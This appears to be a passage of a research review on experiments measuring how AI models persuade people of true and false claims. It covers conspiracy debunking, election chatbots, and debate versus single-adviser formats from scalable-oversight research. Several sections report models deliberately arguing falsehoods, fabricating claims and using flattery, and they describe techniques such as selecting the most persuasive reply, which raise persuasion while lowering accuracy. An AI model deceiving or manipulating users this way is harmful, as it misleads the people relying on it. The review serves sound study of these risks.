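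An adviser then discussed five of the questions with each participant. On the last of these, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, so one of them was right and the other wrong. Because they started out disagreeing, the participant's existing belief could not be counted as persuasion.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, an OpenAI model. GPT-5 changed people's answers 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. Human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, respectively.

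The gap for humans was statistically significant. GPT-5's gap fell just short of the usual standard (p = .06): if truth made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The difference between the two gaps was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that humans have a truth advantage that GPT-5 lacks. It included only 140 final conversations with GPT-5 and could easily have missed a real advantage.

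Much of the human advisers' gap came from cases where they had to argue against the answer they had given when they took the same test beforehand. In those cases, they succeeded 74% of the time if their assigned position was true and only 26% of the time if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the gap was much smaller, 56% to 43%. People seem to be especially bad at defending a claim they know to be false.

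AI models have a milder version of this problem. Across the four experiments, they gave up their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend the truth. They gave up most often, more than half the time, when they had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day-10 size on day 5, when the answer is obviously day 9. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and others like it. Some of the truth advantage may therefore come from older models' failure to keep defending falsehoods, which wouldn't limit a manipulator who uses a newer model.

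The researchers combined the conversations in which the adviser's past record could not distort the comparison, and found that AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The gap depended heavily on how confident people had been in their answer. The estimated advantage for truth was about 1 percentage point for someone who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who had been 90% confident.

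Almost all of this came from people who were confident and right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success rate fell from 82% to 60% against people with the right answer, but only from 83% to 77% against people with the wrong answer. Knowledge gives people something to check an argument against, while confidence in a mistake offers much less protection, at least on questions like these.

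This fits the conspiracy experiments well. Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure, which is where Jones and colleagues would predict no truth advantage. It also suggests that talking convinced skeptics into a conspiracy theory would be harder than talking convinced believers out of one. That prediction calls for caution, though, because the confidence analysis was exploratory and a sourdough puzzle has no bearing on people's sense of who they are. In the conspiracy studies, debunking also did relatively worse among people inclined to believe such theories.

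Confidence is also a poor guide to who needs protection. The researchers had chosen hard questions, and participants gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence. Of those answers, 45% were wrong. People also tend to consult AI about things they are unsure of, so they will often be talking with it when accurate arguments have the least advantage.

### False answers with and without explanations

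Having to give reasons might make it harder for an AI to mislead people, because a false answer needs a bad argument and people could notice the flaw. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this in their third experiment. Some participants talked with an AI adviser (GPT-4.5, also from OpenAI), while others saw a single line stating which answer was correct, with no explanation. The last question was always the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always gave the wrong answer to it.

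The bare statement changed 17% of these answers and the conversation changed 42%. Although explanations give people something to check, false reasons were far more persuasive than a false assertion, even with people who had been, on average, 95% sure of the right answer.

Reasons may still help true answers more than false ones. On the earlier questions in that experiment, among people who never learned whether the adviser was right, conversations persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false answers 48% of the time. Bare statements showed no sign of a truth advantage, succeeding 25% of the time for true answers and 32% for false ones. A persuader who has to explain a false answer risks saying something the listener can recognize as wrong.

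One weakness of the comparison is that people may have been reacting partly to the adviser and not just to the argument. Each adviser was either right on all of the earlier questions or wrong on all of them, and the gap between true and false answers was small in people's first conversation (65% versus 59%) and grew later.

The conversations give some idea of why false explanations work. When defending a false answer, models made false statements in 94% of conversations and seldom misled people with true statements alone. When defending a true answer, they relied more on mathematics and general principles. But flattery, which works equally well for any conclusion, was the tactic most closely associated with success. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success, although flattery in the adviser's opening message also predicted success.

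### Advisers that are always wrong

A listener who can't judge an argument might still learn to judge its source. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants found out the correct answer after each conversation. By the last question, an adviser that had been right four times out of four changed people's answers 95% of the time, and one that had been wrong all four times did so 61% of the time. People had learned from the adviser's record, but most of them still followed advice from a source that had never been right. (These were questions they had been quite unsure about.)

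In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference. An adviser that was always right persuaded them 90% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 89% of the time.

The third experiment confirmed this by randomly assigning people to receive feedback or not. This time, the final question was one they had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, the reliable adviser succeeded 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the unreliable adviser did better, 48% to 38%, but the difference was not significant.

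People without feedback rejected many of the unreliable adviser's false answers but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even people whose feedback showed that the adviser was wrong every time thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as deliberate deception.

Trust in AI advisers also started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. Beth Barnes had worried that an AI could earn people's trust on matters they can check and then mislead them about matters they can't. In a small version of this in the first experiment, an adviser gave four correct answers and then argued for a false one, persuading 96% of the 24 people who faced it. But a manipulator may hardly need to earn trust this way, since most of that trust was already there in the first conversation.

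People rarely get quick, authoritative feedback on the beliefs that manipulators care about. Parents who decide against a vaccine because of a chatbot will usually never find out whether the chatbot was right, since most unvaccinated children don't catch the disease the vaccine prevents. So people are unlikely to discover on their own that a source is unreliable. This gives correctors another reason to expose the source as well as rebut its claims.

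These experiments may exaggerate how easily people follow bad advice. Participants earned nothing for being right, and in the first experiment the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers had money at stake and became more resistant to Claude's wrong answers as the quiz went on. Payment could explain the difference, but the studies differed in too many other ways to tell.

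### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

Political questions often have no correct answer, so nobody can say which side is the corrector. But researchers can still check the individual claims an AI makes and ask whether more accurate conversations persuade better.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position, talked with one of 19 AI models that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers then used an AI system with web access to check the 466,769 factual claims the models had made. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

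Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

| What the researchers varied | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness | +2.3 | −2.2 |
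| Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Training the AI to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The two training methods in the table used open models from Meta, which anyone can download and modify. To choose replies by their predicted persuasiveness, the researchers had the chatbot write at least 12 versions of each message. A second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This method made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a manipulator can use it without an AI company's permission.

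Personal data mattered much less. Giving the AI information about the person added only 0.4 points on average, which weakens the idea that manipulators will win because they are more willing to collect personal data.

More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Training on earlier conversations improved accuracy without reducing persuasion. Among open models of different sizes given the same basic training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Pushing a given model to be as persuasive as possible does seem to reduce accuracy. In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims and 16%.

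### Whether inaccuracy helps to persuade

This pattern has two possible explanations. Inaccurate claims might persuade people better than accurate ones, because a model can invent exactly the fact it needs. Or making more claims might be more persuasive, and a model might become less accurate because it keeps adding claims after it has used its best material. The difference matters for correctors, who would be at a disadvantage in every sentence if false claims were more persuasive.

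The evidence favors the by-product explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model told to use fabricated information with the same model given the ordinary instruction to provide facts. Fabrication lowered persuasion by 0.7 points, which was not a statistically significant change. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly a 1.7-point loss to a 0.3-point gain, so any benefit was small. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of lying. Across all the versions of the AI they tested, those that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

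In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who co-authored both this study and the conspiracy research, likewise says that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

But a later study of AI and human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People whose partner had made more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

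If false claims persuade as well as true ones, the side that can produce more claims has the advantage. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, when prompted to focus on facts, made about 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. An honest persuader who removed the nine or ten inaccurate claims without replacing them might therefore be around 3 points less persuasive, which is substantial given that a typical conversation in the study moved people by about 9 points.

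A corrector can usually avoid this disadvantage by replacing false claims with true ones. There are many true claims to make about the moon landing, for example. The corrector is more likely to run short of them when a subject is new, as in the days after the Trump shooting.

However, the 0.3-point figure may not apply to conspiracy beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, the AI that kept its replies short made fewer claims and did at least as well, perhaps because a few claims that addressed a believer's own reasons were enough. A long list of claims may work better on topics people often haven't thought much about, such as tax policy.

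### Conversations compared with single messages

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study also compared conversations with a 200-word message written by the same model. The message moved people by 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, and conversations moved them 2.9 and 3.6 points more. A single message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, a somewhat smaller share than Costello and colleagues found for conspiracy theories.

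An earlier and smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A smaller study could easily miss a difference of only about 3 points. The benefit may also come from the extra information in a conversation rather than from the interaction itself. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the AI could fit much more information into them than into 200 words.

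This makes conversation useful to both manipulators and correctors, but probably not decisive for either. Either side does about as well by showing a short message to three people as by holding conversations with two.

### Chatbots that argue for election candidates

Researchers can also use elections to test whether accuracy matters, because the same model can argue for either candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and said before and after the conversation how they would vote if the election were held that day.

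In the American experiment, with more than 2,300 people, talking with an AI shifted support for a candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the research. The effect was largest among people who opposed the candidate the AI argued for. Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points toward Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later.

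The AI had instructions to stick to facts, and most of its claims were accurate. But in all three countries, and with different models, claims for the right-leaning candidate were substantially less accurate than claims for the other candidate. Vargiu and Nai think the models may have more information that supports one side, which would make errors uneven even when nobody asks for inaccurate claims. An AI also did the fact-checking, so political bias in its ratings could explain part of the difference, although Lin and colleagues tested the ratings for reliability.

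If accurate arguments were much more persuasive, the AI should have done consistently worse for right-leaning candidates. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate after talking with an AI that supported that candidate rather than the opponent.

| Country | Left-leaning or more liberal candidate | Right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris: +3.1 percentage points | Trump: +2.2 |
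| Canada | Carney: +8.4 | Poilievre: +9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski: +9.5 | Nawrocki: +6.3 |

The right-leaning candidate gained less in two countries and more in the third, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. This comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the candidates also differed in many other ways. But it gives little sign that inaccuracy made the AI less or more persuasive.

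When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, people's intention to vote for Poilievre rose by 2.5 percentage points over the conversation, compared with 7.2 points without that restriction. Costello and colleagues had seen a similar drop in persuasion when they took the evidence away from their debunking AI. But Lin and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in voting intentions for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

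### AI against expert human persuaders

Before AI, persuasion depended on human skill, and some causes could attract or afford better advocates than others. A 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with people of varying skill, all arguing for the same British policy positions in text chats. Random members of the public moved people's views by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

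The debaters did not improve significantly after several hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This again suggests that the AI's advantage lies mainly in how much information it can provide.

People who talked with the AI also gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked with professional canvassers, so the AI's advantage extended beyond slider ratings. But after a median of ten months, its effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

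When both sides switch from people to AI, the side with the weaker advocates gains more. Suppose a health agency employs people as persuasive as the elite debaters, and a group spreading a vaccine rumor relies on ordinary volunteers. The agency starts with an advantage of 3.6 points per conversation. If both sides adopt the same AI, each moves people by about 13 points and the agency loses its advantage. The switch would instead help correctors if a few volunteer fact-checkers faced a government with professional propagandists. Hackenburg and colleagues add that when both sides depend on the same AI, the companies that supply it gain power over the contest, because they can decide which positions it will argue for.

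Replacing people with AI may also remove a check on lying. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, using GPT-5 instead of a human adviser raised the success rate from 65% to 78% for true claims, but from 33% to 63% for false ones. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, using Claude instead of a human added 4.4 percentage points to the benefit of truthful persuasion and 7.3 to the harm of deceptive persuasion. Neither comparison is conclusive, because true claims had less room to improve and the difference in Jones and colleagues' experiment could be due to chance. But in both, AI increased the effect of deception more than that of truthful persuasion, plausibly because people argue badly for things they don't believe. Manipulators who once had to find sincere believers or good liars can now use a model instead.

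## Experiments in which people hear both sides

After Hackenburg and colleagues published their 2025 study of AI persuasion in British politics, the political scientist David Broockman said that if both sides of an issue used such chatbots, "I would guess it would cancel out", and people would hear better arguments from each. *AI Chatbots Change Political Opinions With Inaccurate Information*, a blog post by the company Winsome Marketing, quotes him second-hand and disagrees. It argues that a truthful side will lose to one that lies, because people found inaccurate information the most persuasive. That misreads the study, in which telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The post also objects that the two sides may not have equal resources, which is a harder objection to answer.

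Broockman was talking about political opinions, where it would be fairly good if opposing arguments cancelled out. That would be less reassuring for factual claims, because people would keep any mistaken beliefs they already had. In experiments where two AIs argue about a factual question in front of the same person, people's beliefs have usually become somewhat more accurate.

### Competing messages before AI

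Political scientists had already asked whether opposing messages cancel each other out. They studied frames, which present an issue by stressing one consideration over others. For example, a hate group's rally can be framed as a matter of free speech or public safety. Most early experiments showed each participant one frame, and opinions shifted easily. In 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that people who follow a political dispute usually hear both frames. When they showed participants both, the frames largely cancelled each other out, and people took the position that fitted their existing values.

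In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman had one group of people rate the strength of frames, then showed a separate group different combinations of strong and weak ones. Two strong frames roughly cancelled each other out, but a strong frame beat a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often.

This suggests that a manipulator can't win just by repeating a weak argument. But "strong" here meant that people found the frame persuasive, not that it was accurate. In the bunking experiments, the cases for and against a conspiracy theory moved undecided people about equally far, so Chong and Druckman's results suggest that the two would cancel out if people heard both.

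### One adviser or two

Most experiments with two AIs come from AI safety researchers, who want to know whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They usually compare the two-sided debate that Irving and colleagues proposed with consultancy. In consultancy, one AI argues for a single answer, which is wrong about half the time, and the judge can question it.

Consultancy resembles a world in which manipulators and correctors reach equal numbers of people but each person hears only one of them, whereas in debate everyone hears both. Comparing the two formats therefore shows what changes when people hear both sides instead of one.

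Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran 448 sessions of each format with 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. In each session, a participant first judged whether a claim was true (for example, that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones). They then heard from one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, could ask questions, and judged the claim again. The researchers gave the models scientific sources to cite.

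The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after. The figures for correct and incorrect lone advisers are calculated from the published session counts.

| Who the participant heard | Everyone | Mainstream views | Skeptical views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AIs on opposite sides | 63.2 → 70.1 | 64.2 → 71.1 | 62.0 → 69.0 |
| One AI (all sessions) | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.4 → 56.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
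| One AI, arguing for the right answer | 61.9 → 83.9 | 63.0 → 86.1 | 60.9 → 81.8 |
| One AI, arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9 → 37.4 | 63.9 → 28.6 | 57.7 → 46.8 |

People who heard only one adviser became 22 percentage points more accurate when the adviser was right and 23 points less accurate when the adviser was wrong. The two effects therefore almost cancelled on average when each side reached the same number of people and nobody heard both, much as they did in the bunking experiments. When the same person heard both sides, accuracy rose by 7 points.

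A lone wrong adviser overturned 51% of the correct answers it argued against, with a rate of 61% among people with mainstream views and 39% among skeptics. A lone right adviser overturned 75% of the wrong answers it argued against, so the truth had some advantage in these disagreements. That advantage did not raise average accuracy because most people started out right, which gave the wrong advisers more answers to overturn.

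The skeptics may have resisted wrong advice better because they distrusted the AI. Of the skeptics who had already given a wrong answer, 28% dropped it after the adviser supported it, compared with 9% of people with mainstream views. These percentages come from only 47 and 43 sessions, so the difference could be partly chance.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points from where people started, both for people with mainstream views and for skeptics. The paper reports that debate helped the mainstream group most, by 15.2 points, but that figure compares final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, in which people heard from a lone adviser. About half of that difference comes from the harm the lone advisers did. Among skeptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not statistically significant.

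The second AI helped mostly by keeping people from giving up correct answers. Among people who began with a correct answer but little confidence in it, 41% gave it up after hearing a lone adviser, compared with 12% after a debate. Among those most confident in their correct answer, the figures were 27% and 13%. Debate was not clearly better than a lone adviser at correcting wrong answers. Among people who were confidently wrong, 33% corrected their answer after a debate and 42% after hearing a lone adviser, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

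Debate also left people with more sensible levels of confidence. Their average squared error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they talked with a lone adviser. Answering "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, so by this measure people did worse after consultancy than if they had always given that answer.

The same few dozen people produced all 896 sessions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each session had involved different people. The questions were also narrow and technical, so a skeptic could judge a claim about cloth masks without giving up the belief that officials lied about the pandemic. The two groups also began with almost the same accuracy.

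### A larger study with unfamiliar topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each participant chose which of two statements was true, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again.

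One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger planes in the 1970s. The AI defending the true statement argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and it cited Concorde. The other AI replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist. It said officials had funded some research and moved on when supersonic travel proved unworkable.

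In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. People became more confident in both experiments, but more so after consultancy, where confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 even though their answers had not improved.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Only 92 people took part in the main debate experiment, and their accuracy happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so regression to the mean could account for part of the rise. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with others. When all three experiments are pooled, accuracy among the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a rough 95% interval from 5 to 16. Random switching can't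 explain that gain, because it can't raise a group's accuracy above 50%.

The pooled figures show the same protective pattern as the COVID-19 study. After reading a debate, people gave up 16% of their correct answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. After talking with a lone adviser, they gave up 44% of their correct answers and corrected 41% of their wrong ones. (The consultancy figures come from only 80 people.)

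The formats also differed in more than the number of AIs, which further weakens the comparison. People read a finished debate but chatted live with the lone adviser, and a live conversation may make people feel more involved or more obliged to agree. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants could interact with the AIs in both formats, which makes its comparison cleaner.

Carro and colleagues also sorted people by whether they held an accurate general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic planes exist. In the main debate experiment, people with a false general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, and people with an accurate one went from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant by itself. If the pattern is real, reading a few hundred words of debate helps misinformed people most but still leaves more than half of them with the wrong answer.

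There is little evidence that the benefit spreads to related questions. When the researchers asked about a different aspect of the same topic after the debate, accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. The paper describes this as transfer, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

After reading a debate, some participants discussed the question in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Majority voting in groups of three did better, improving accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterward, probably because independent errors cancel out in a vote but spread in discussion.

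### When AI models are the judges

Carro and colleagues' results give people little reason to rely on their own AI assistant to decide between two conflicting sources, as they may start to do. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and three small open models also got worse.

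The researchers then instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief and others to start from a true one. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 judges further toward their starting beliefs. Judges with a true belief went from 91% to 93% correct, and judges with a false belief went from 13% to 8%. These changes were small and not statistically significant, but they were larger and significant in the version that asked about a different aspect of the topic. A debate gives every listener some arguments for what they already think, so hearing both sides could make people more divided. The human participants showed no sign of this division, since those with false beliefs moved toward the truth.

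However, when panels of AI judges discussed the question among themselves after the debate, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer, even though the right ones had been more confident. This counts against the idea that truth wins arguments. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

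The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time. The gap in favor of the truth was wider in panels of seven.

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive among identical judges, or that the models stuck more firmly to the false beliefs in their instructions. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a model following an instruction to believe something false is not much like a person who has come to believe it. The result is still a reason not to treat the answers of several copies of one model as independent opinions.

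### What the debaters can see and the listener can't

Earlier debate experiments produced larger gains, because the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AIs argue about the plots of science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with a lone adviser and 88% after a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the story got about 89% right.

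The judges could also trust verified quotations, because a tool marked a quoted passage as verified only if it matched the story exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only these quotes. A dishonest debater could choose passages selectively but couldn't get invented ones verified. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which a rival reveals whatever a persuader hides.

The results with lone advisers also fit that theory. In an earlier experiment with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, according to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). An opponent who knows the story can quote the missing passage.

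Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince. This made AI judges more accurate in debates, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent, but less accurate in consultancy, where advisers with the wrong answer gained more than those with the right one. If this carries over to the public, progress in AI will help correctors when both sides are present and manipulators when they have the listener to themselves.

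*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the benefit of debate depended on the hidden text. It used AI models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. But they did clearly better with debate than when answering alone only if the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't. On the other questions, debate helped little or not at all. Where there was an article, judges did better by reading it themselves than by hearing a debate about it.

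Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to outperform because the adviser is wrong half the time. That criticism is fair if the aim is to supervise an AI that is usually honest, but consultancy is the right comparison when manipulators and correctors have equal reach.

In another version of the experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend. When judges heard from only one adviser, they believed it about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices, but they also doubted right ones slightly more. This version is relevant to honest mistakes, such as a health agency's chatbot giving wrong information about a new drug.

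These results suggest that a correcting AI will help the public most when it can give people relevant information they don't have and prove that it's true. It can often do this in disputes about vaccines and past events, where the evidence exists but few people have read it. It can do so less often in disputes about very recent events, such as a shooting three days ago.

### Why this is more than cancelling

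People's accuracy rose by 7 points in one study and about 10 in the other after they heard both AIs argue. The true side's arguments must therefore have influenced them more than the false side's when they could compare the two.

The gains in Carro and colleagues' study are especially informative because its conditions made the truth hard to identify. No tool verified quotations, the researchers told participants not to look anything up, and the AI with the false statement had to construct evidence for it. Participants still seem to have found some basis for judging, perhaps what they remembered about Concorde or the weakness of one side's replies.

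In the COVID-19 study, AIs in debates used conflicting evidence more than lone advisers did. Two models that rated the arguments both detected this strategy in about 67% of debate cases, compared with 43% to 56% of cases with a lone adviser. An opponent probably helps partly because it attacks specific claims, which a listener talking with only one AI would have to do without help.

The COVID-19 figures also give a rough estimate of whom correctors should try to reach. Someone who hears only the manipulator's AI becomes about 23 points less likely to be right. If they also heard the corrector's AI, they would instead become 7 points more likely to be right, an improvement of about 30 points. For someone who has heard neither side, talking with the corrector's AI would improve accuracy by 22 points. If these numbers hold elsewhere, a corrector with a limited budget does more good by reaching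 the manipulator's audience than by reaching people who have heard neither side.

But a corrector who can reach few people is still at a large disadvantage. In the earlier town example, even if everyone the corrector reached came from the manipulator's audience, 900 people would still hear only the manipulator's side.

### What a debate leaves out

These experiments probably differ most from real life in how much attention people pay. Participants agreed to hear both cases and were paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In a field experiment with 3,160 people, some used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single assigned conversation with an openly persuasive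 chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, since a chatbot can't force its users into an argument. If people rarely raise a subject, a correcting AI that waits for them to do so will achieve as little as a manipulator's AI. The study used a policy question, though, and someone worried about a vaccine may bring it up much more often.

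Debates also give both sides equal space. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, each debater got 150 words per turn and a lone adviser got 300, so judges read the same amount either way. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words. These limits stop a manipulator from making twenty claims when the corrector has time to answer only five. Outside an experiment, someone might spend an hour with a chatbot that supports their suspicions and half a minute with one that doesn't.

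The debaters in the two human studies from 2025 and 2026 were also equally able, since both sides used the same model. Real opponents may differ in ability. If only one side uses AI, that side has a large advantage, because AI clearly beat champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Participants in a debate also know that each AI is arguing for a side. The interface in Carro and colleagues' study told them which statement each AI was defending, and the two statements openly contradicted each other, which was a strong hint to be suspicious of both AIs. A manipulator, by contrast, can present a chatbot as a neutral assistant and has no reason to include an opponent.

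### Separate conversations

In ordinary life, a person would more likely talk with one side's chatbot and perhaps, a few days later, with the other's. No published experiment seems to have tested separate conversations with two opposing chatbots, either on the same day or several days apart. Such an experiment would be the most direct way to measure $E_b$, the earlier formula's term for the effect of hearing both sides.

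Two designs come fairly close to testing this. In the bunking experiments of Costello and colleagues, a correcting AI followed the deceptive one and more than reversed its effect, but only after the researchers had admitted the deception. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a study of 480 people in Japan, put a second AI in the same chat as a persuader and instructed it to counter the persuader's latest message. But the study was about conformity, or whether people follow another AI that lets itself be persuaded, and the persuader encouraged people to do something rather than arguing for a factual claim.

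Separate conversations would probably be harder for the corrector in one way than a debate, where each AI can see and answer what the other has said. A corrector that talks to the person days after the manipulator has no access to the earlier claims unless the person remembers and mentions them. People may forget the details of an argument but keep the impression it left, which is hard to rebut.

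Older research suggests that timing could also determine which side wins. In 2010, Chong and Druckman published experiments in which people received opposing political messages either together or days or weeks apart. Messages received together cancelled each other out. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

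Suppose two chatbots can each move a person 12 points on a 100-point scale, and half of any effect disappears within a month. Someone who starts at 50 talks with the manipulator's AI and rises to 62. A month later they have drifted back to 56, and talking with the corrector's AI then brings them down to 44. If the corrector's AI goes first, the person ends up at 56. The side that speaks last gains 6 points from timing alone, which would help manipulators who wait until the week before an election.

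The order matters much less if the first message's effect doesn't fade. The effects of AI conversations against conspiracy theories have lasted at least two months, while the effects of AI on political attitudes have mostly shrunk over time. Speaking last may therefore be a larger advantage in politics than for conspiracy theories. But a conversation is an unusually engaging way to receive a message, and people who have spent ten minutes defending their reasons to a chatbot may behave more like Chong and Druckman's careful thinkers. That would give the advantage to whichever side reaches them first.

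## Tests of what AI models will argue for

In most experiments so far, the AI would argue as readily for manipulators as for correctors. Outside the laboratory, a model's developer also influences what it will argue for. If a model refuses to argue for false claims, it remains fully useful to correctors but is of little use to manipulators. Developers could therefore give correctors an advantage even if people are no better at recognizing true arguments than false ones.

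### An instruction to argue accurately

In their third study, Costello and colleagues tested a truth constraint, an instruction or trained habit that limits a model to claims it judges accurate. They used the standard GPT-4o with 818 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The model was no longer allowed to invent evidence, and its instructions required accurate and truthful arguments whichever side it argued.

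When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second study, where the same model was free to lie. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 in the second study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The constraint therefore reduced the manipulator's effect by more than half and the corrector's by little or nothing. In the conversations where the model argued for the theory, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

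Bunking became weaker for two reasons. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. It often presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect it had without the constraint.

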